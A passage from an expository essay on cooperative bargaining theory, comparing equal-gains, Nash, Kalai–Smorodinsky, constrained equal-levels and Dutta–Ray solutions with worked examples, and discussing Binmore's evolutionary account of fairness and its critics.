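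But in this example equal gains makes Adam give up 15 units that the temporary place could have given him, without benefiting Eve. Similarly, if location 7 is the only place to meet, both gain 20 and Adam discards 10. Letting him keep the extra 10 would break monotonicity, because his gain would fall from 30 to 24 when the other locations opened. Full efficiency and monotonicity therefore conflict when the parties cannot compensate each other, and equal gains satisfies only a weak form of efficiency, in which no other outcome is better for everyone. Someone who cares more about avoiding waste can reject monotonicity.

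Kalai defends monotonicity axioms partly because they give parties an incentive to cooperate. Under Nash's solution, Eve would want to keep location 7 closed or hide its existence. Applying the participation condition a second time, with the existing agreement as the fallback, looks like monotonicity, but it protects whichever agreement came first. If Adam and Eve already meet at location 6, Eve can refuse to move to location 7, but if they had started at location 7, Adam could refuse to move to location 6. Kalai's axiom requires the same outcome wherever they started.

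The proportional rules also lack scale invariance. Doubling all the numbers for Adam's welfare, including his fallback, moves the equal-gains solution from location 6 to location 4, where he and Eve now each gain 30. Nash's solution stays at location 7. Ślepowroński remarks that suitable rescaling can produce any point in the game, so equal gains gives a definite answer only to the extent that the common scale is definite.

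Another objection is that the axioms describe problems only by their payoffs, so they link any two problems with the same fallbacks and nested feasible sets, even if the underlying situations are unrelated. Rachmilevitch accepts this criticism of interim improvement and adds that it applies equally to step-by-step negotiation.

Samet and Kalai (1985) show in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* that when groups can also cooperate separately, the egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones, given some other weak axioms.

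### Agreeing before or after uncertainty is resolved

Suppose Adam and Eve will carry out one of two projects, and a coin toss will decide which. The first gives Adam a gain of 16 and Eve a gain of 4, and they cannot transfer any of it. The second produces a gain of 20 that they can divide as they like. They can wait for the toss or agree beforehand on what to do in each case.

| Rule | Expected gains if they wait | Expected gains if they agree first |
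|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 7 and 7 | 10 and 10 |
| Nash | 13 and 7 | 10 and 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 13 and 7 | 12 and 8 |

An early agreement can give Eve 16 of the 20 from the second project to make up for her small gain from the first. Nash's solution does this, which makes Adam worse off than if they had waited. Under equal gains, agreeing early makes both better off, because if they wait and the first project comes up, Adam must again discard 12. The largest total is 20 on average no matter when they agree.

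Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this comparison into two axioms. If problem $S$ arises with probability $p$ and problem $T$ otherwise, concavity requires that nobody lose by agreeing early:

$$f\big(pS + (1-p)T\big) \ge p\,f(S) + (1-p)\,f(T).$$

Linearity requires the two sides to be equal, so that timing makes no difference to anyone. Myerson proved that a linear and efficient rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a total. The second theorem shows that a rule satisfying concavity, efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian, so these axioms together do not single out equality. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes the first theorem for two people by identifying how a linear rule must choose when several outcomes have the same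 total.

An egalitarian rule satisfies concavity because the average of two equal divisions is also an equal division, and the parties can always reach it by agreeing early. This holds whether the rule equalizes levels or gains. Myerson's rules choose from sets of welfare allocations without reference to fallbacks, so the theorem supports equal gains only if one measures welfare from the fallbacks.

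The axioms are also open to dispute. A rule can violate concavity without causing anyone to withdraw. Under Nash's solution, Adam would prefer to wait for the toss, but waiting also ends in an agreement that both accept. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Nash had misgivings about independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can hurt one party's position more than the other's, which seems to call for an adjustment. If locations 9 and 10 close, for example, Adam loses his best prospects, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers his gain from 26.9 to 24.8. The outcomes under Nash's solution and equal gains don't change. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) shows that a weaker version of the axiom allows rules that lie between Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

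The proportional rules can also be derived by considering uncertainty about fallbacks. Bossert and Peters (2022) do this in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, using a weakened form of an axiom under which nobody loses by agreeing before the fallbacks are known.

If one accepts Myerson's axioms, the participation condition can be used to choose between the two remaining kinds of rule. Suppose every unit Eve gives up in the first project is worth two to Adam, and the possible gains range from 10 for Adam and 5 for Eve to 30 and −5. The total is largest at 30 and −5, which Eve would refuse, so a purely utilitarian rule fails the participation condition. Maximising the total only among outcomes that nobody would refuse gives 20 and 0. If the second project gives each of them 10, their expected gains from waiting are 15 and 5.

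Before the toss, however, this restricted rule selects 30 and −5 for the first project because Eve's expected gain is still positive. The expected gains are then 20 and 2.5, so Eve loses by agreeing early, and the rule violates concavity. Of Myerson's two kinds of rule, only an egalitarian rule that measures welfare from the fallbacks passes both tests.

This reasoning assumes that an early agreement still binds Eve after the toss. If she can withdraw then, she will never accept −5, and the restricted rule gives 15 and 5 whether the two agree early or late. That rule then satisfies concavity and the participation condition without equalising gains. So this argument from consent to equal gains works only if the parties are free to refuse once they know their fallbacks but no longer free to leave once they know which project they face.

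## Equal levels with a guaranteed minimum for each party

The constrained equal-levels rule makes final levels as equal as possible while guaranteeing every party at least its fallback payoff. Like equal gains, it always satisfies the participation condition, so it is the main counterexample to the claim that only equal gains is stable.

### Filling up from the bottom

Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2020), in *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems*, define the rule by what each party receives from the surplus. A party with fallback $d_i$ receives

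$$\max(\lambda - d_i,\; 0), \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ chosen so that these amounts add up to the surplus.}$$

Each party ends at $\lambda$ or at its fallback, whichever is higher. In the main example $\lambda$ is 40, so the second party receives the whole surplus of 30. The parties end at 60 and 40, as they do under the outside option principle.

The rule raises the party with the lowest level first, and parties that reach the same level then rise together until the surplus runs out. In an example from Calleja and colleagues, four parties have fallbacks of 0, 1, 3 and 8 and share a surplus of 8. The first unit raises the lowest party from 0 to 1. The next four units raise the two lowest parties from 1 to 3. The last three units raise the three lowest parties from 3 to 4. The fourth party stays at 8 and gets none of the surplus.

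| Rule | Final levels |
|---|---|
| Equal gains | 2, 3, 5 and 10 |
| Constrained equal levels | 4, 4, 4 and 8 |
| Equal levels | 5, 5, 5 and 5 |

One can also find $\lambda$ directly by adding the surplus to the sum of the $k$ lowest fallbacks and dividing by $k$, using the largest $k$ for which the result is above the $k$-th lowest fallback. With $k=3$ the result is 12/3 = 4, which is above 3. With $k=4$ it is 20/4 = 5, which is below 8, so $\lambda = 4$ and the fourth party gets none of the surplus.

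### Why no other acceptable division is more equal

Calleja and colleagues use the Lorenz comparison to define when one division is more equal than another. They list the payoffs in each division from lowest to highest and add up the lowest one, the lowest two, and so on. A division Lorenz-dominates another with the same total if none of its sums is smaller and at least one is larger. In the example, the sums are 4, 8, 12 and 20 under the constrained rule and 2, 5, 10 and 20 under equal gains, so the constrained rule is more equal.

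Some pairs of divisions cannot be ranked in this way. The divisions 15, 15, 25, 45 and 10, 20, 30, 40 have the same total, but the first gives more to the worst-off party and the second gives more to the three worst-off together. Jaffray and Mongin (2003), in *Constrained Egalitarianism in a Simple Redistributive Model*, recall a theorem by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya about the pairs that can be ranked. If one division Lorenz-dominates another, it ranks at least as high on every measure of social welfare that never gives an extra unit more weight when its recipient is better off. People who disagree about how much priority the worse off should have can therefore agree on the ranking.

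Calleja and colleagues prove that the constrained rule Lorenz-dominates every other way of sharing the whole surplus without taking anything from anyone. In the example, the fourth party must keep at least 8, so the other three can share at most 12. The most equal way to divide 12 among them is four each. Any other division either gives the fourth party more than 8, which leaves less for the rest, or divides the 12 unequally. Either way, some of the sums get smaller. The same reasoning works for any number of parties, because those above $\lambda$ already have the least they would accept.

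A group that wants final levels to be as equal as possible, but needs everyone's consent, can equalise levels except where a party would otherwise lose. The participation condition therefore doesn't require it to equalise gains.

### The axioms that separate the rules

In their 2019 paper, Calleja and colleagues show that among rules that never take anything from a party, only the constrained equal-levels rule satisfies three axioms:

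- Efficiency: the parties share out the whole surplus.
- Path independence: sharing the surplus in instalments, with the levels reached so far as the new starting points, leads to the same result as sharing it all at once.
- Less first: a party gains nothing if its fallback exceeds another party's by at least the whole surplus.

The proof for two parties is short. Suppose their fallbacks are 60 and 10. If the surplus is 30, less first gives the first party nothing, and efficiency gives the second all 30. If the surplus is 70, path independence allows them to share 50, the difference between their fallbacks, and then the remaining 20. The second party must receive all 50, which brings both to 60. The three axioms together imply that parties with equal starting points receive equal amounts, so each then gets 10 and ends at 70.

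Equal gains is efficient and path independent and never takes from a party, but it violates less first. Ordinary equal levels is also efficient and path independent, and it satisfies a slightly weaker version of less first, but it sometimes takes from a party. The participation condition is therefore a reason to reject ordinary equal levels, but the choice between equal gains and the constrained rule depends on less first. That axiom gives priority to the worse off and has nothing to do with consent. It is also demanding, since with fallbacks of 60 and 10 it gives the whole surplus to the second party whenever the surplus is 50 or less, and someone who prefers equal gains can reject it.

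A result in *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2010) also leaves the choice open. The paper studies how to divide a resource, such as money for health care, among people who start from different levels of welfare and differ in how much they benefit from it. It looks for rules under which nobody ends up with both less of the resource and a lower level of welfare than someone else, changes in the amount available or in the number of people affect everyone already present in the same direction, and dividing the resource in two steps gives the same result as dividing it all at once. Exactly two rules meet these requirements. One gives everyone the same amount of the resource, and the other is a version of the constrained equal-levels rule. If a unit of the resource adds one unit of welfare for everyone, equal amounts of the resource mean equal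 gains.

The two-step requirement is related to the step-by-step axiom from which Kalai derived equal gains. Kalai also assumed that a party's gains are treated the same whatever its starting level, which already excludes the constrained rule. Without that assumption, negotiating in steps is compatible with both equal gains and the constrained rule.

### The party that gains nothing

At 60 and 40, the first party gets what it would have had without the agreement. It therefore has no reason either to sign or to refuse, and a small loss or a better offer could make it leave. On this objection, the constrained rule meets the participation condition only formally.

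If taking part has a cost that the figures omit, the first party's fallback should be raised to include it. A first party that would spend 3 on lawyers and meetings has a real fallback of 63, and the rule then gives it 63. If there is no omitted cost and the party is indifferent between signing and not signing, a small margin above its fallback is enough. A margin of 5 leads to 65 and 35, which gives the first party a reason to sign and is still much more equal than 75 and 25. The objection therefore supports giving the first party some gain, but not necessarily the same gain as the second party.

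If every party must gain something, there may be no most equal division. A gain of 1 for the better-off party leaves the levels more equal than a gain of 5, and a gain of 0.1 leaves them more equal still. A smaller gain is always possible unless money comes in indivisible units.

Requiring a positive gain for everyone can have stronger consequences when combined with other axioms. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) shows that such a requirement can replace efficiency in Nash's theorem without changing the result, and Nash's solution coincides with equal gains when the parties can transfer money. However, the participation requirement isn't what excludes equal levels here. Nash's scale invariance applies to the zero point of each party's welfare scale as well as its units, so it rules out any comparison of final levels even without that requirement.

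A better version of the objection concerns effort. If the first party could raise the total from 100 to 115 at a cost of 1 to itself, equal gains would add 7.5 to its payoff and the constrained rule would add nothing. A fixed margin wouldn't help, because it doesn't grow with the total, but a small share of the surplus would. If the first party received a tenth of the surplus on top of its fallback, its payoff would rise from 63 to 64.5, which more than covers the cost. The share needed depends on the cost of the effort, and there is no general reason why it should be half.

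Uncertainty about the fallback is another reason for a margin. Suppose the first party knows its fallback, but everyone else knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range around 60. The first party accepts any offer that is at least as good as its fallback. If it refuses, the second party gets its own fallback of 10. The table shows the chance of acceptance and the second party's expected payoff for two such ranges.

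| Offer | Accepted, range 50 to 70 | Second party expects | Accepted, range 40 to 80 | Second party expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 50% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 65 and 35 | 75% | 28.8 | 62.5% | 25.6 |
| 70 and 30 | 100% | 30 | 75% | 25 |
| 75 and 25 | 100% | 25 | 87.5% | 23.1 |
| 80 and 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The first party rejects an offer of exactly 60 half the time, and the second party does better by offering more. With the narrower range, the second party's best offer is 70 for the first party and 30 for itself, which the first party always accepts. With the wider range, its best offer is 65 and 35, which the first party might reject. To be certain of acceptance, it would have to offer 80 and keep 20.

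Equal gains, calculated from the average fallback of 60, gives the first party 75. That is 5 more than it needs to consent in the narrower range and 5 less than it needs in the wider one. The margin a party needs depends on how uncertain its fallback is, but equal gains sets the margin at half the estimated surplus. If the total were 80 instead of 100, the first party would get only 65 and would refuse if its true fallback were 68, even though another division could have benefited both parties.

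Equal gains has an advantage when everyone will learn the fallback later. Suppose the first party's fallback will turn out to be 60 or 20 with equal probability, while the second party's is 10. Under the constrained rule, the first party gets 60 or 50 if it waits, an average of 55, but only 50 if it settles now on the basis of its expected fallback of 40, so it has a reason to delay. Under equal gains, it expects 65 whether it waits or settles now. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, uses axioms about such uncertainty to characterise a family of "linear" solutions that includes both equal gains and Nash's solution. However, the first party's reason to delay is weaker than a reason to refuse would be, since 50 is well above its expected fallback.

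### When groups can leave

With three or more parties, an agreement can fail even if no party would leave on its own. Suppose A, B and C can produce 100 together. Each would get 0 alone, but A and B could produce 90 without C, while C can produce nothing with only one of the others. Equal gains, equal levels, and equal levels with each party guaranteed what it would get alone all give each party a third of 100. A and B then get 66.7 between them, so they would do better to leave together and produce 90.

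The core is the set of outcomes in which no party or group could do better by leaving. Here A and B must get at least 90 in total, so C can get at most 10. Many divisions satisfy this.

| Division | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Dutta and Ray's solution | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90 |
| Nucleolus | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 95 |
| Shapley value | 48.3 | 48.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
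| Nothing for C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The nucleolus makes the smallest gain that any group gets over what it could get alone as large as possible. Here A and B together gain 5, and C gains 5. The Shapley value gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one by one in random order. C adds 10 if it joins last, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise.

The allocation in every row except the first is in the core. *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2021) compares ten solutions on a class of games that includes this one. Equal surplus division, the paper's version of equal gains, always gives each party at least its individual fallback, but sometimes gives a group less than it could get on its own. Six of the others, including the nucleolus, the Shapley value and Dutta and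 Ray's solution, always give both individuals and groups at least what they could get on their own. So if groups can leave, requiring consent can rule out equal gains, and it still doesn't single out one alternative.

Equal gains already subtracts what each individual could get, but subtracting what each group could get is harder. A and B can divide their 90 in many ways, so that figure gives neither of them a definite fallback. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) takes up this problem and derives a solution from Nash's axioms plus one new one. The solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, but only among outcomes that no group would reject. What a group could get therefore limits the outcome but isn't subtracted when measuring gains. In the example, this gives 45, 45 and 10.

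Vohra and Ray also distinguish what a party gets if it does nothing, which they subtract, from what it can get by leaving, which only sets a limit. Their theory therefore allows either 75 and 25 or 60 and 40 in the main example, much like the models of alternating offers. For transferable utility, they connect their theory with a "pragmatic" ethic of making overall payoffs as equal as possible without causing anyone to leave.

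### Dutta and Ray's solution

In *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, Dutta and Ray (1989) introduced the idea of pursuing equality as far as voluntary participation allows. They imagine people who believe in equality as a social ideal but act selfishly in daily life. These people agree on a rule before anyone knows what they will be able to produce. Later, individuals and groups will leave if they can do better elsewhere.

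Dutta and Ray apply the rule to groups that leave as well as to the whole society. In their example, an economy of worker-managed firms has a constitution that sets how every firm must share its earnings. The constitution also applies to workers who leave to found a new firm. A and B would therefore have to share their 90 equally if they left, so they cannot object to an agreement that gives either of them more than 45. This requirement makes it harder for groups to object than in the core. From the agreements that survive, Dutta and Ray select one that no other surviving agreement Lorenz-dominates. They prove that there is never more than one such agreement.

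Their method of calculation starts at the top:

1. Find the group with the highest average output per member, and pay each member that average. If several groups tie, take the largest.
2. Set these members aside, and value every remaining group by what it would add to them.
3. Repeat until everyone has a payoff.

In the three-party example, the averages are 45 for A and B, 33.3 for all three and 0 for every other group. A and B have the highest average, so they get 45 each, and C gets the 10 it adds. With two parties and fallbacks of 60 and 10, the first party alone has the highest average, 60 compared with 50 for the pair, so it gets 60 and the second party gets the remaining 40, as under the constrained rule.

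The two solutions also share growth in the same way. Calleja and colleagues (2019) show that when only the total for the whole group increases, Dutta and Ray's solution divides the increase according to the constrained equal-levels rule. If A, B and C could produce 120 instead of 100, C would receive all the extra 20 and end at 30. At 135 all three would have 45, and they would share any further increase equally.

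These results hold for convex games, in which a party adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it. Formally, if $v(S)$ is what group $S$ can produce, then for any two groups

$$v(S) + v(T) \le v(S \cup T) + v(S \cap T).$$

The three-party example is convex, since C adds nothing to A alone but 10 to A and B together. Dutta and Ray prove that in every convex game their solution exists, lies in the core and Lorenz-dominates every other outcome in the core. In such games, one division is therefore the most equal of all those acceptable to every member and subgroup.

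Calleja and colleagues show that in convex games two conditions are enough to identify the solution. First, it must lie in the core. Second, for any level of welfare, the parties at or above that level must together receive no more than they could produce without the others. The best-placed party gains nothing from cooperating, and the second condition extends this to groups. A and B are both above 10 and together get exactly the 90 they could produce without the third party. As with a single party, one could give them a small margin, for example with 46, 46 and 8.

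### Paying for a public good

One of Dutta and Ray's examples shows why the choice between equal gains and equal levels matters. Three people have 20, 5 and 2 in money (Dutta and Ray leave the richest person's wealth variable). They can pay for a public good, such as a park, which costs 1 per unit of size. A park of size $y$ is worth $2\sqrt{y}$ to each person who shares it. Someone acting alone would buy a park of size 1 and gain 1. Together the three would buy one of size 9, which is worth 6 to each and costs 9 in total.

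| Arrangement | Payments | Final levels |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 1, 1 and 1 | 21, 6 and 3 |
| Equal gains | 3, 3 and 3 | 23, 8 and 5 |
| Constrained by individual fallbacks only | 5, 3.5 and 0.5 | 21, 7.5 and 7.5 |
| Dutta and Ray's solution | 5, 3 and 1 | 21, 8 and 7 |

Under equal gains, no group here would do better by leaving. The two richest people would do better by leaving the constrained rule based on individual fallbacks, because they could get 29 together and it gives them only 28.5. Dutta and Ray's solution prevents this by moving half a unit from the poorest person to the second. So allowing groups to leave can count against either of the simple rules, depending on the case.

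Under equal gains everyone pays 3, however rich they are, because everyone benefits equally from the park. This follows from a principle that Luce and Raiffa defended in 1957: giving a player money before a game doesn't change the game's strategic character, so it shouldn't affect how the players share the gains. Dutta and Ray accept the principle for theories that predict what selfish players will do, but reject it for a rule that also expresses a concern for equality. They think that if three equally rich people pay the same for a public good and one then becomes twice as rich, that person should pay more.

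Voluntary participation limits how much more the richest person pays. Under Dutta and Ray's solution, the richest person pays 5 and would still pay 5 with a fortune of 1,000, because anyone asked to pay more than that would do better to buy a small park alone. The three people pay 25%, 60% and 50% of their money, so the richest pays the smallest proportion. Dutta and Ray point out that making the payments any more progressive would take the outcome outside the core.

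Jaffray and Mongin extend the same method to targets other than equality, in which people should receive different shares because of, for example, their needs or their work. If the first party in the main example supported twice as many people as the second, the target would be 66.7 and 33.3. Neither party would refuse this, so the target needs no adjustment.

### When no division satisfies everyone

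Outside convex games the solution may not exist. In another of Dutta and Ray's examples, rescaled here, the first party can produce 100 with either or both of two others, who can produce nothing without it. The only outcome in the core gives the first party all 100. If the second party were given anything, the first and third could leave, produce 100 themselves, and share the amount the second would have received.

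Dutta and Ray's restriction on groups that leave makes more outcomes acceptable. A departing pair must split its 100 equally, so any division that gives the first party more than 50 is acceptable. A division of 51, 24.5 and 24.5 is more equal than one of 52, 24 and 24, and the division keeps getting more equal as the first party's payoff falls towards 50 and the other two share the rest equally. But at exactly 50, 25 and 25, the second party could leave with the first and double its payoff without reducing the first party's. There is therefore no most equal acceptable division, for the same reason that there was no smallest positive margin.

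Dutta and Ray mention that this problem can be avoided by letting a group leave only if every member strictly gains. The first party then has no reason to leave the division of 50, 25 and 25, which becomes the solution. With this change, a solution exists in every game where separate groups can always produce at least as much by merging, but its properties differ from those of the original. Vohra and Ray prove a similar existence result for their own solution.

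Requiring outcomes to lie in the core doesn't solve the problem. Jaffray and Mongin describe a game with four parties and a total of 100, in which the second and fourth could produce 60 together and the third and fourth could produce 70. The divisions 15, 15, 25, 45 and 10, 20, 30, 40 both lie in the core, and no other core outcome is more equal than either. The Lorenz comparison cannot rank them, so the parties need a further judgement about equality to choose between them.

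The core can also be empty. Suppose any two of A, B and C could produce 90 on their own. Each pair would then need at least 90 to stay, which adds up to at least 270 across the three pairs. That sum counts every party twice, so the three parties would need at least 135 in total, but together they can produce only 100. Some pair would therefore want to leave under any division, including equal gains.

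Suppose a group leaves only when every member strictly gains, and must then share equally. The most equal stable division gives two parties 45 and the third 10. Any of the three could be the one with 10, say C. C could offer to leave with A and give A 50 of the 90 they can produce together, which would make both better off. The division is therefore stable only if A and C would stick to an equal split after leaving.

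## Agreements that nobody enforces

A party that signs an agreement can break it later, and often no court or government will prevent this. Binmore argues that people who bargain fairly maximise a weighted sum of their welfare if an outside authority enforces the result, but share their gains in fixed proportions if nobody does. This supports equal gains more strongly than the participation condition alone, which only rules out some outcomes.

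### Bargaining without knowing one's position

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, starts from a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used, and which Rawls called the original position. Adam and Eve choose a social arrangement as if each had an equal chance of turning out to be either of them. Until they agree, they remain in their present arrangement, which Binmore calls the state of nature, so their fallback payoffs are their status quo payoffs.

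Suppose Adam and Eve can choose between two arrangements and cannot compensate each other. The first gives Adam a gain of 30 over the state of nature and Eve a gain of 10. The second gives each a gain of 16. Someone with an equal chance of being either person expects a gain of 20 from the first and 16 from the second, so both choose the first. If an outside authority enforces this choice after they learn who is who, the arrangement with the larger total takes effect, as in Harsanyi's theory.

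Without such an authority, whoever turns out to be Eve demands a new draw, because she gains 10 but could expect 20 from drawing again. The next person to become Eve does the same. Under the second arrangement, a new draw would bring 16 again, so nobody asks for one. In general, the expected gain from a new draw is the average of the two gains, which exceeds the smaller gain whenever they differ. Only equal gains therefore avoid demands for a new draw, and the parties choose the largest equal gains available.

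Binmore adds a social weight for each person, $w_A$ and $w_E$, to represent how their society compares Adam's welfare with Eve's. If $x$ stands for final payoffs and $s$ for payoffs in the state of nature, the two results are

$$\text{with an enforcer: maximise } \; \frac{x_A}{w_A} + \frac{x_E}{w_E} \qquad\qquad \text{without one: } \; \frac{x_A - s_A}{w_A} = \frac{x_E - s_E}{w_E}.$$

With equal weights, the second formula is the equal-gains rule. If Adam's weight is twice Eve's, he gains two units for every unit she gains. With an enforcer, a larger weight is a disadvantage to the person who has it, because each unit of their welfare adds less to the sum.

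Binmore remarks that the second formula applies Rawls's maximin principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, to weighted gains over the state of nature. In the main example, with fallbacks of 60 and 10, this gives equal gains if the weights are equal, whereas applying maximin to final payoffs gives equal levels.

Rawls and Harsanyi both assumed that people would keep the hypothetical agreement, Rawls because of a "natural duty" and Harsanyi because of a moral commitment. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, objects that nobody is entitled to make up a way to enforce it. If people will cheat on an agreement when they can, they will also cheat on the procedure for reaching it, so the procedure must give nobody a reason to cheat.

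### What the new draw adds

Requiring that nobody want a new draw is stricter than the participation condition. Eve gains 10 under the first arrangement, so she would not go back to the state of nature. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, says Binmore requires that people in worse positions have no incentive to walk away from the social contract. That requirement alone would allow the first arrangement, and equality follows only because Eve compares her position with a new draw.

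Yet no new draw can take place. Binmore acknowledges that Adam knows he is Adam and must pretend that he could become Eve. He suggests that this habit of thought grew out of real uncertainty. Foragers whose luck varied from day to day could insure each other by agreeing in advance to share food, much as vampire bats give blood to hungry roostmates that have helped them before. People later extended the same reasoning from their own possible futures to other people's positions.

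Extending the argument to permanent differences removes the original incentive. An unlucky forager can expect to be lucky another day, but a party with a permanent fallback of 10 will never have the other's 60. If it rejects its share, it gets whatever the two parties can obtain without an agreement. In slave economies the disadvantaged could not even leave. Seabright suggests this as a possible reason why societies between the age of foraging and modern times were so unequal.

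Exact equality also requires that people can reopen the agreement without losing anything. If the person who demanded a new draw lost 4 units by doing so, gains of 19 and 13 would stand, because the person with 13 could expect only 3 more from the draw.

The draw also doesn't explain why Adam and Eve should measure welfare from the state of nature. Someone might much prefer being Adam with 75 to being Eve with 25, even though both have gained 15. If everyone compared final payoffs in this way, only 50 and 50 would be acceptable under the draw, but Adam would reject it and keep his 60, so no division would pass both tests. Measuring from the state of nature avoids this problem because equal gains never take anyone below it.

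Binmore justifies this starting point by citing experiments in social psychology that support "equity theory", according to which people consider a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to that person's worth. But he adds that, according to the same literature, how people measure gains and worth depends heavily on the context.

### The folk theorem

An agreement without an enforcer can last only if each party does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium. In each round, Adam and Eve each choose to cooperate or cheat. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0.

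In a single round, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, $\delta$ measures the parties' patience as in the model of alternating offers, and any cheating leads both to cheat forever. Cooperation is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \; \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Very unequal agreements can last in the same way. Suppose that in every five rounds, Adam and Eve both cooperate in three, and in the other two Adam gets 3 and Eve gets nothing. Adam averages 2.4 per round and Eve 1.2. Suppose also that if either departs from this pattern, both cheat forever after and get 1 per round. Both will then keep to the pattern if they are patient enough, although Adam gains 1.4 per round over mutual cheating and Eve gains only 0.2.

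The folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, generalises this result. If parties are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other and can observe what the others do, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it as punishment. In Binmore's simplest version, this includes every outcome that both parties prefer to the state of nature.

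Binmore uses the folk theorem to explain how people cooperate without an enforcer, and he stresses that it leaves an "embarrassingly large number" of stable agreements. In his theory, fairness evolved as a way to choose among them. Agreements with unequal gains can be just as stable once adopted, so the argument for equal gains comes from how the parties choose an agreement.

Even equal levels can be stable. The theorem uses the payoff that a party can secure while others punish it, which may be less than it would get if they left it alone. If the sabotage in the earlier example could continue indefinitely and hold the first party to 15, that party would do better to accept 50 each than to break the agreement, provided it expected the other party to accept its own losses from the sabotage. Binmore describes a milder case among foragers, called "tolerated stealing". Someone who thinks that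 another person has more than a fair share of food takes some of it, and the owner cannot resist if the rest of the group agrees.

Other procedures can also select a stable agreement without an enforcer. In a comment published with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden gives the example of two drivers meeting at a crossroads, where, in his experience, the first to arrive has priority. Drivers follow this convention because they expect others to follow it, and they come to see breaches as unfair, but they don't imagine bargaining from behind a veil of ignorance. Binmore replies that he too believes social norms evolve gradually, but that Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something real about how fairness norms in particular work. The case for equal gains depends on this claim about human psychology as much as on the absence of an enforcer.

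### Weights that follow bargaining power

The weights determine how equal the gains are. Binmore traces them to the family, where evolution should lead animals to care about relatives according to how many genes they share. A full cousin's welfare would then count for one eighth of one's own. People later learned to treat strangers as a kind of relative, and culture determined how close a relative each stranger was.

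Binmore expects social evolution to change the weights until the fair outcome matches Nash's solution, which is the outcome he predicts for rational bargaining. In the Meeting Game, the weights would settle at three to two, the ratio of Adam's gain to Eve's under that solution.

If the parties can transfer welfare one for one, Nash's solution gives them equal gains, so the weights become equal. The theory supports equal gains in this case, but hard bargaining would lead to the same division. In other cases, the gains can remain unequal indefinitely. Once the weights have settled, the fairness norm leads to the same division as bargaining would, so it makes a difference only while the weights are still adjusting, for example after a new opportunity appears.

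Ślepowroński objects that an outcome weighted in this way may have "very little to do with equality of anything". Existing power affects both the state of nature and the weights, whereas Rawls designed the original position to exclude such advantages. Binmore had already accepted much of this description. He regards fairness as a way of balancing power, not a substitute for it, and argues that people will not consent to a reform on grounds of fairness if it seems unfair by their own customs. But he does not expect the weights always to favour the powerful. His theory suggests that people will consider it fair for someone of high status to receive a smaller share than someone of lower status.

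### Whether self-interest is enough

Seabright doubts that a sense of fairness could have evolved in the way Binmore describes. If foragers watched each other closely enough to deter all cheating, they could simply have bargained over what to do, and anyone held back by a sense of fairness would have lost out to tougher bargainers. If they could not watch each other so closely, fairness might have helped them coordinate, but determined cheats would have undermined many of their agreements. Someone who found honey in the forest, for instance, could eat some and hide the rest.

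Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that fairness evolved before human language was advanced enough for negotiation. He also thinks monitoring takes almost no effort in a small group, and recalls that his neighbours in a village enjoyed keeping track of his comings and goings. The first reply answers the question about origins, but it limits what the theory implies for parties who can negotiate. Binmore agrees that people could choose an agreement equally well through self-interested bargaining, and that such bargaining often replaces appeals to fairness in modern commerce.

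Gintis (2006) questions the folk theorem itself in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, arguing that the equilibria it describes lack dynamic stability in games with several players. Seabright is persuaded by Gintis's argument that cooperation can break down dramatically when retaliation is even slightly unreliable. Ross (2006) defends Binmore against both critics in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*. Binmore replies that no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could meet Gintis's standard of stability. He expects populations to drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs.

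Seabright's own explanation is that many people return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off. A few such people can change how everyone behaves, because others then benefit from a reputation for trustworthiness. Binmore thinks these motives are usually weak, but he presents a model in which they have a large effect. Eight employers and nine workers deal with each other anonymously for a fixed number of periods. Each has a one-in-eight chance of being an automatic reciprocator, who pays high wages or works hard until someone fails to do so. In one equilibrium, the self-interested players imitate the reciprocators until the final period, when the self-interested workers stop working hard.

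The disagreement affects how to respond to cheating. If only punishment sustains agreements, the remedy is closer monitoring or harsher penalties. But Seabright cites some evidence that higher penalties for tax evasion can reduce compliance, because honest taxpayers conclude that many others are cheating. Binmore argues that without tax audits, public services would soon run short of money.

### A coin flip that binds nobody

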